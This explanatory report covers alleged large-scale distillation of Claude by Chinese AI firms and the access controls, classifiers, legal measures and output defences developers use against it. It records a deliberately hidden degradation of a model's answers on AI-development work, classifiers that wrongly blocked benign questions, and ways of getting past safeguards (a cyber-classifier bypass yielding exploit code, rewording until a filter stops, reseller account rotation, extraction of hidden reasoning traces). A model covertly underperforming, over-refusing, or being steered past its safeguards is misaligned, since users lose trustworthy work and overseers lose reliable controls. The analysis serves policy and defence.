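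The companies used Claude in several ways that a text-only API allows. DeepSeek had it grade answers against a rubric, which is the teacher-as-judge method. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of new practice tasks for reinforcement learning instead of answers to imitate. Having a teacher write these tasks can save a rival some of the work that remains after the imitation stage.

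Two more publications followed in September. On the 8th, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). According to CyberInsider, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not say by how much.

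Anthropic's September disclosure was larger than its earlier ones. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba. That total may include the 28.8 million in the June letter, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

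The new figure quickly made other totals out of date. In October, SCSP still counted 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, using only the February and June disclosures. The four companies' figures in those disclosures add up to 45.35 million. SCSP's total is lower apparently because it added Anthropic's rounded 16 million from February to the 28.8 million from June.

### How the requests reached the models

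Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused companies therefore went through resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations". A reseller controls many accounts with the developer or with cloud companies that offer the developer's models. It forwards a customer's request through one of these accounts and returns the answer, so the developer sees the reseller's account and not the customer. If the developer closes an account, the reseller switches to another.

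Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Spreading the traffic across accounts also makes each one look ordinary. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts average about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day over 45 days. A programmer using a coding agent could easily exceed that rate. The traffic may have been uneven, though, with a few very busy accounts and many quiet ones.

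ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, reports that some companies bought users' transcripts from resellers, so they did not need to send the requests themselves. Companies also secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. This would have given them realistic questions as well as Claude's answers, without having to pay anyone to write prompts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the trade in other people's conversations harder to stop than direct requests.

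### Replies from the companies and Beijing

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. TechInformed found no public response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to Anthropic's February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

The day after Reuters reported the letter, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation.

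On 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions, the Chinese government replied directly for the first time to the accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too closely to depend on copying them.

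The complaint about a double standard is only partly fair. American companies do distil models, including their own, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate. It objects to fake accounts and broken terms of service, and a company can usually distil a freely downloadable Chinese model without either. But this distinction matters more for deciding who behaved badly than for judging how much a rival gained, because a student model learns the same amount from an answer whether or not its owner had permission to collect it.

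### How much the counts prove

Outsiders cannot check the counts. Anthropic described its methods in February but did not publish the traffic records, and SCSP calls the figures unverified allegations. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on selling them chips, so it gains if the government believes its accusations.

Anthropic's identification of the companies looks more reliable than its totals. It traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of similar conduct. The agencies' accusations would corroborate this further if they rest on the government's own intelligence,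 but less if the agencies relied mainly on what the developers told them.

Even an accurate count of exchanges would not measure how much training data a company obtained. A coding agent can send dozens of requests while working on one problem. If each task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks. Some requests may also have come from a reseller's other customers, or from staff who wanted help with their work, as when MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software. But the totals could also be too low, because a count of the company's own requests would not include transcripts bought from resellers.

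The evidence that Claude's answers were used for training is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic found that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that only wanted help with its software might also have switched, but probably not so abruptly or in such volume. The switch suggests that MiniMax valued answers from the newest model, but it does not show how much those answers improved MiniMax's own model.

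Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, well short of the million or so prompts that Lambert considers normal for the imitation stage. He thinks DeepSeek probably used Claude as a judge to start off an internal model or run a small training experiment. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's count does little to support the agencies' view that distillation was central to DeepSeek's strategy.

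The gap between American and Chinese models did not shrink steadily after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began. SCSP estimates from a chart of Epoch AI's capability index that the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind in January 2025 and about 9 points behind that November. This does not show that distillation failed, because Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without it. But if distillation was the core of their strategy, it was not enough to keep the gap from widening. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much the Chinese industry relies on distillation.

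### A problem with the advisory's dates

The agencies' account of DeepSeek cannot be entirely right. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini", which is not the name of any OpenAI model. If they mean GPT-4o mini, that was available in time too.

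Later versions could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and followed V3 with V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If "R1 and V3" refers to the whole model families, DeepSeek could have trained the May version of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7, and V3.2 on outputs from every model on the list.

Even on that reading, the dates don't fit. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of 2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them in the period the agencies give. Either the period is too short or the list includes models that DeepSeek used later. The agencies may have combined a list of every model DeepSeek had queried with the names of its two best-known products.

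The mistake matters because it affects what people conclude about the original R1, whose release persuaded many that China had nearly caught up. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, which could have learned from very few of the listed models. Mahmood (2026) notes in written testimony for a House committee that DeepSeek itself described using external data to improve R1. Some of that data may have come from OpenAI's models, but none could have come from the Claude models on the agencies' list, which were all released after R1.

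The list for Moonshot is also imprecise. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have distilled that model on its own computers without an account. These problems don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, but they are a reason to rely on the advisory only for its general account, not for which teacher model helped train which student.

### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

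The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because it came out too late.

The dates do leave little time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. For part of that time nobody could buy access to Fable. Freifeld reports that the US Commerce Department restricted the model on 12 June and that Anthropic responded by disabling it worldwide.

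Moonshot could still have collected about 1.9 million exchanges in the three days before the restrictions if it had matched the average rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign, 640,000 a day. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that such a campaign can start distilling a different model almost immediately.

Using the answers would have taken longer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives K3's reported training cutoff as early 2026, so its pre-training data probably predates Fable's launch. Moonshot could then have used Fable's answers only in the later stages of training. Imitation usually comes near the start of those stages, so Moonshot would have had to either repeat much of the later training in about a month or add a short round of imitation near the end.

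Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that K3 learned from Claude, and probably mostly from Fable, although he calls distillation "nothing close to the whole story". K3 was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights, and he thinks its size explains many of its gains. A preliminary, unofficial estimate put its score on Epoch AI's index exactly on the trend for Chinese models. An unusual contribution from Fable should have put K3 above that trend. But the trend may already include the benefit of distilling earlier American models, so K3's place on it doesn't show that Moonshot managed without them.

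Another possible clue is that one tester found K3 oddly poor at cybersecurity for a model that codes so well. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that safeguards on the leading American models may make cyber tasks hard to distil, which would leave the student model weak at them. But the commenter thought it more likely that open models in general still reason less well.

Anthropic reports one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This makes it more plausible that someone collected Fable's answers, but the period covered extends weeks past K3's launch. The agencies and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot gathered Fable data and K3 gained little from it. Anything K3 gained from Anthropic's models more likely came from older Claude models. The agencies say Moonshot used several of these, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which had been on sale for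 months. The Chinese ministry's argument about short intervals is therefore fairly strong against the claim about Fable, but not against the broader claim of distillation.

### Why rivals went after answers

If the accusations are broadly right, several Chinese companies thought Claude's answers were worth a large, organised effort. Fox News quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. The companies risked sanctions and bad publicity, and some returned to the same models after losing accounts. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which an automated researcher needs for the engineering part of its work.

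The cost was probably modest, however. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, as Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax, the campaign involved 288 billion tokens. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, so 288 billion tokens would cost between $0.9 million and $4.3 million. Mowshowitz calls K3 modestly cheaper than Claude Opus, so the total would be somewhat higher at Claude's list prices, although shared subscriptions could have reduced the bill. Spending a few million dollars shows that Alibaba expected some benefit, but not that it expected the answers to replace a leading model.

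A preference for distillation also doesn't show that answers are as useful as weights, because a rival has to consider the chance of success as well as the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would save ten months of research but had a 5% chance of working, while distillation would save two months with a 90% chance. Distillation would save 1.8 months on average and attempted theft only half a month, so the rival would sensibly choose distillation even though a successful theft was worth five times as much. If the developer's security got worse and the chance of theft rose to 30%, attempted theft would save three months on average and become the better choice.

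The distillers' behaviour suggests that they wanted more than ordinary answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to invent the reasoning behind its answers, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces, and ClawBeat reports that Alibaba's largest campaign targeted the chain-of-thought reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anyone with the weights could have generated these traces directly.

At least one company reportedly decided against distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance has since become a very large customer for OpenAI's models through Microsoft, so it seems to have found paying for access worthwhile even without distilling.

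The campaigns also aren't evidence of how many people tried to steal weights. Developers have a chance to notice distillation requests, but a theft may go undetected or unannounced. An AI company can also run a distillation campaign with its own engineers but might leave a break-in to a state's hackers. Anthropic describes a group with apparent links to the Russian state that stole valuable software, a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. A state could steal model weights in the same way while its country's AI companies kept collecting answers for distillation.

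## Controls on who may query a model and for what

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China when the accused companies were collecting its answers, so a ban alone evidently did not keep them out. Developers can also check customers' identities, look for linked accounts, warn one another about suspicious customers, and screen each request before a model answers it. Checks on customers hinder a rival regardless of why it wants the answers. Only screening could let a developer serve a customer while refusing to help it with AI research.

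### Regional bans and identity checks

To enforce a regional ban, a developer can check where a request comes from, which country issued the customer's payment card or phone number, and who owns the company behind the account. These checks keep out rivals that apply in their own name, but not those that buy access through resellers. They also fail if a cloud company sells the same model under looser rules, as Microsoft does when it sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance.

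Stricter checks can make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has strengthened verification for the kinds of access that resellers exploited most, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. If this added $100 (an invented figure) to the cost of each account, the 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost another $2.5 million, about as much as the model's answers may have cost. That might deter a small company but would probably not deter one of Alibaba's size. Stricter checks would also delay honest customers and shut out those who live in an unsupported country or lack the required documents.

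### The export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly demanded much stricter controls. On the 12th, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected organisations could use, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Greenberg Traurig's legal briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular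 frontier model.

Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. An IP address may show a user's location, but it does not show their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

No one has publicly linked the order to distillation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports, citing anonymous sources, that officials may have worried that a group linked to China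 would reach Mythos this way.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, after about 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. (In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who was not supposed to get them.) In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Next Web mentions no commitment to check nationality.

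The episode showed that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at a few hours' notice. With months to prepare, a developer could ask for passports, as banks do. But an American citizen could still open accounts for a reseller, and the rule would heavily burden companies with foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig points out that these companies would have to trace every internal tool that sends requests to the model, because export law can treat use by a foreign employee in the United States as an export. AI developers also employ many foreign researchers, so a permanent rule could slow the leading company's research as well as its rivals'.

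### Finding linked accounts

Closing accounts would work better if a developer could find a reseller's whole network at once. Accounts in the same network may share payment details, send requests at the same hours or use nearly identical prompts. Just Security reports that Anthropic looks for such behavioural "fingerprints" and runs classifiers that search its traffic for signs of distillation.

A developer can compare requests over time only if it keeps them. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including requests that arrive through cloud companies. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. The policy is still a burden on businesses with confidential material, such as hospitals and law firms. Anthropic is preparing a system that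 would let large customers store the data themselves while automated monitoring runs on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can use the newest Fable model with no retention until that system is ready. This makes it harder for Anthropic to notice a pattern in their requests.

Bans do little lasting damage to a reseller with spare accounts. Just Security reports that when Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. If each account survived for a week and its replacement took six hours, a rival would lose access about 3% of the time.

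This kind of detection probably works better against distillation, which involves thousands of similar requests, than against research use. A rival's engineers who want help with their own code send varied requests, much as the staff of any other software company would.

### Warnings between companies

When one developer closes a reseller's accounts, the reseller can move its customers to another developer's model. Developers can make this harder by sharing details of the closed accounts, such as payment cards, internet addresses and typical prompts, but they can only warn each other about activity that one of them has already caught. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a customer that one company wrongly suspects could lose access to several models.

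Companies are cautious about this because an agreement between competitors about whom to refuse can look like an illegal boycott under antitrust law. In 2014, US regulators issued guidance that made it safer for companies to share warnings about cyber threats, and IFP wants similar guidance for distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, suggests building on an existing antitrust exemption for cybersecurity information, but when he wrote in July, that exemption was due to expire on 30 September.

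The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill before Congress in August, would protect companies that share such warnings. But the protection is only an affirmative defence, which a company must prove after someone has sued it. IFP expects a company could usually raise this defence only after a long and expensive exchange of documents, which might discourage it from sharing warnings. IFP therefore wants the bill to require courts to dismiss such cases promptly.

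The protection would also need limits, because the companies sharing warnings compete with some of the customers they might exclude. Warnings about stolen payment cards or false names are easy to justify, but a shared list of companies building rival models would be much closer to the kind of boycott that antitrust law forbids.

### Classifiers that judge each request

Even requests from genuine accounts must pass classifiers, smaller AI systems that determine whether the main model may answer. Fable 5's launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. If one flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

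Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past a classifier still can't reach anything dangerous. This annoys ordinary users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after the launch. Anthropic built an improved cybersecurity classifier in response to the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in that report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more routine coding and debugging.

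Distillation is harder for a classifier to detect, because a student and someone collecting training data could send the same request, such as one for a proof with every step explained. Even when the classifier correctly flags a request, a distiller who has switched on the fallback still gets an answer from Opus, which may be good enough to train on. Because of the notice, the distiller also knows which answers came from the weaker model and can discard them.

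### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 also had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic left out of the launch announcement and described only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had decided to make Fable less effective at "frontier LLM [large language model] development" because recent models could accelerate their own development, and it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker precautions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which gives as examples building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure to train one model on many computers, and designing AI chips.

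Unlike the other safeguards, this one was invisible. Fable would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic said it might weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or giving it a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

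Researchers objected within hours, and many were angrier about the secrecy than about the limit itself. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, explains that if Fable gave him bad advice about a model he was training, he could not tell whether Fable had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Lambert, who trains open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way, and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier, as it did for biology.

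Others objected to the limit itself, whether or not Anthropic disclosed it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hinder people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

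Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card to match.

Anthropic said it hid the limit because users who can see when a safeguard acts can try different wordings until it stops acting (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, and Anthropic warned that it would catch more innocent requests.

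The argument is reasonable, but it applies least to the rivals Anthropic was most worried about. A large AI company could run the code Fable wrote, compare it with code from other models and notice if Fable performed unusually badly at one kind of task. It also knew from the system card what to look for. An academic with a small budget would have found this much harder.

### The rule in force now

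Anthropic's current guidance for Fable 5 and 5.1 still limits a "narrow set" of AI development tasks. The examples in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* are distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a low-level program that makes a chip perform a particular calculation efficiently. Pretraining pipelines were among the examples in June but are no longer listed. The limit on kernels could matter to Chinese companies that have to use domestic chips, though Anthropic does not specify which chips it means.

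When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Anthropic's apps switch the user to an Opus model by default. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a rival's existing code could trigger one even if one of its engineers asked an innocuous question.

Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks as AI development or distillation before Fable writes anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attempts to get past the classifiers, but it is too small to deter a company. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a rival could try 1,000 wordings of a 10,000-token request for about $100.

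It is less clear what applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The product page names the same two subjects and does not mention AI development or distillation. It also recommends the model for machine-learning "research loops", in which the model tries a change, measures the result and improves on it. Anthropic may have dropped the limit or may not advertise it. Vetted customers can apply for fuller access in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the product page lists no equivalent for AI researchers.

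### Why AI research looks like ordinary programming

An engineer might ask a model to speed up the code that loads training data, find out why a training run became unstable, or judge whether one set of results is really better than another. The engineer could be working on a frontier language model or on a shop's product recommendations. Ready runs a small travel website and has trained a model to rank its search results. He has also fine-tuned CLIP, a model that connects images with text and was frontier research about five years earlier.

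The clearest sign of frontier work is its scale. Few businesses other than AI developers need to train one model on thousands of chips, which may be why Anthropic's examples focus on infrastructure. But researchers usually test new ideas on small models first, and those experiments can look like student projects. The learning-rate experiment described earlier would not obviously fall under any of Anthropic's examples. A rival could also remove the remaining clues by changing names in the code and sending it in fragments.

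Even an accurate classifier would flag many innocent requests, because frontier development is so rare. Suppose that 300 in every million requests are for frontier development, the share that Anthropic expected its first limit to affect. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In every million requests, it would flag 270 frontier requests and about 1,000 innocent ones, so nearly four in five flagged requests would be innocent. Anthropic could make the classifier less sensitive, but then more frontier requests would get through. The actual error rates are not public, though Anthropic reports that AI development is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

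A rival that runs into the limit loses only the difference between Fable and the next best model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's head of product management put its lead over other frontier models at 10 to 20 points. The lead is now smaller on some tests. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a software-engineering benchmark, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 74.6% on a test of scientific research, against 68.1%. One developer's limit therefore does little to slow a rival's research unless the other leading developers adopt similar limits, and an agreement to do so would raise the antitrust problem again.

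### What the law covers

In its memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused mostly Chinese companies of large-scale distillation but acknowledged that distillation also has legitimate uses. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The White House also proposed that the government and AI companies share more information about attempts to gain illegitimate access.

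Current US law gives developers little protection against distillation itself, according to Sokhansanj. Copyright does not cover text that a model wrote without enough human authorship. Trade-secret law requires a company to keep its information secret, which is hard to claim for answers that any customer can buy.

He thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is a better fit. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a service's terms has generally not been enough to violate this law. But a company might violate it by using false identities to regain access after a developer has cut it off. Just Security also considers this a promising basis for prosecution but doubts that the United States could enforce charges against people in China.

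Sanctions do not require an arrest. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise them. Just Security argues that the president could act without waiting for Congress, in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, which would require their suppliers to get a licence for American chips and other controlled goods.
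2. The president would forbid American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and would sanction the resellers and individuals involved.
3. If the companies did not change their behaviour, the government would block their assets and ban Americans from dealing with them.

The third step could also lead China to restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States would struggle to replace.

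The Entity List alone would probably not stop distillation. Zhipu AI has been on it since January 2025, yet the US agencies accuse the company of distilling American models released well after that. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu for helping to modernise China's military, not for distillation, and the list mainly restricts goods, but the example still shows that a listed company can go on collecting models' answers. Sokhansanj likewise expects sanctions to be better at punishing distillation than at stopping it.

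Broader laws could apply to many people they are not meant to target. Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS urged Congress in 2025 to make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in violation of its terms of service. But Elon Musk has testified that his company, xAI, distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Under such a law, a developer could also make a competitor's ordinary work a crime by rewriting its own terms of service.

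Sokhansanj warns that new rights over models' answers would hurt small open models and protect companies that trained their own models on other people's writing. He wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to measure how much distillation contributes before Congress goes further. Just Security counters that distillers currently face almost no consequences, so waiting also does harm. While it is so uncertain how much distillation helps, measures against false accounts are easier to defend than a general ban because they don't restrict distillation done openly and lawfully.

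Hardly any of these proposals would affect a rival that pays for a model under its own name and uses it for research. The June order showed that the government can use export controls to cut off access to a model, but it did so for only 18 days and for another reason. In Just Security's plan, only the ban on all dealings would clearly stop American companies from selling access to their models, and ByteDance is not one of the companies it names.

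## Restrictions on what a model's answers reveal

A developer that cannot keep a rival's accounts out can try to make its model's answers less useful for training by withholding token probabilities, hiding the model's reasoning, or altering the answers. It can also mark the answers so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Honest customers receive the same restricted answers unless the developer can tell them apart from distillers.

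### Withholding token probabilities

A developer whose API returns token probabilities can switch that option off. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that these probabilities were once widely available but that many providers have since restricted them.

Withholding the probabilities rules out ordinary on-policy distillation but not training on the teacher's text, so it makes distillation less efficient without preventing it.

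When a provider withholds probabilities, honest customers lose a way to judge how sure the model is. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims could accept the model's category when its probability was 0.99 and send the claim to an employee when it was 0.6. Without the probabilities, the insurer would have to ask the same question several times to see how often the answer changed, which costs more. But most customers only read the text, so of these restrictions, this one would probably affect them least.

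### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

The provider can withhold the reasoning trace and send only the answer, or send the answer with a model-written summary of the trace. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI has sent summaries for its o-series models and Anthropic for Claude 4. They add that leaked source code for Claude Code revealed a similar feature, which summarises what the agent writes between tool calls.

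Traces can be very useful to a distiller. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
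| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, but the student may not have learned that much mathematics. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from the same family, solved 43.59% of GSM8K problems without any distillation. The student could probably also do more mathematics than its score of 0.76% suggests, and the traces may have taught it mainly to work step by step and finish with an answer. On MATH, where that habit is not enough, training on traces raised the student's score only one to five points above what it reached with questions and answers alone.

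Summaries hid only some of this information. Students trained on summarised traces did worse than those trained on full traces, but Allouah and colleagues still call the gains from summaries "nontrivial". Answers alone were generally less useful than summaries. A developer that switches from full traces to summaries should therefore expect to slow distillers down but not stop them.

Removing the reasoning altogether has a stronger effect, at least in mathematics. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of four defences in *DistillGuard*. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, coding and general subjects. Jiang applied each defence to the same answers and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. The last two columns show how much the defence lowered the teacher's own scores, which is what an honest customer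 would lose.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, coding | Customer's loss, maths | Customer's loss, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% | 12% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% | 1% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% | 7% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% | 0% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that substantially reduced student models' performance, and it did so only in mathematics. The coding test has 164 problems, so the apparent improvement from 91.5% to 93.9% is a difference of four problems.

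The 84% loss for customers, a fall in the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, is odd because deleting the working from a finished solution should not make its answer wrong. The procedure may often have deleted or garbled the answer as well. If so, many of the student's training examples lacked a usable answer, and the experiment exaggerates how much protection a developer gets from hiding the reasoning alone.

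Jiang also ran the teacher with its separate reasoning mode off, so the deleted text was the explanation that customers normally see. Large developers hide a separate reasoning trace but still return an answer with an explanation, which leaves both customers and distillers much better off than in Jiang's test.

Customers pay for the tokens in a hidden reasoning trace but cannot read them, which makes it harder to find the step where the model went wrong. A summary may leave that step out. Hidden reasoning is also not fully secure. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports recovering it from commercial APIs.

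### Altering answers so that they teach less

Jiang's results suggest that simple alterations don't work. Students learned as much from paraphrased answers as from the originals, and even when 30% of the answers were wrong, the main effect was slightly worse conversation. However, Jiang compared these students only with students trained on unaltered answers, not with the same model before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation sometimes teaches similar students little or nothing, so the defences may have seemed to fail because there was little or no gain to prevent.

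More elaborate defences choose the alterations that should do a student the most harm. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. The teacher calculates the probabilities of its next token as usual.
2. The developer keeps a small "proxy" model that stands in for the rival's student. Software estimates which tokens would make the proxy worse at its tasks if it trained on them.
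3. The software makes those tokens somewhat more likely, and the teacher picks one.

Estimating the harm at every token is slow. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

`p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_proxy^γ`

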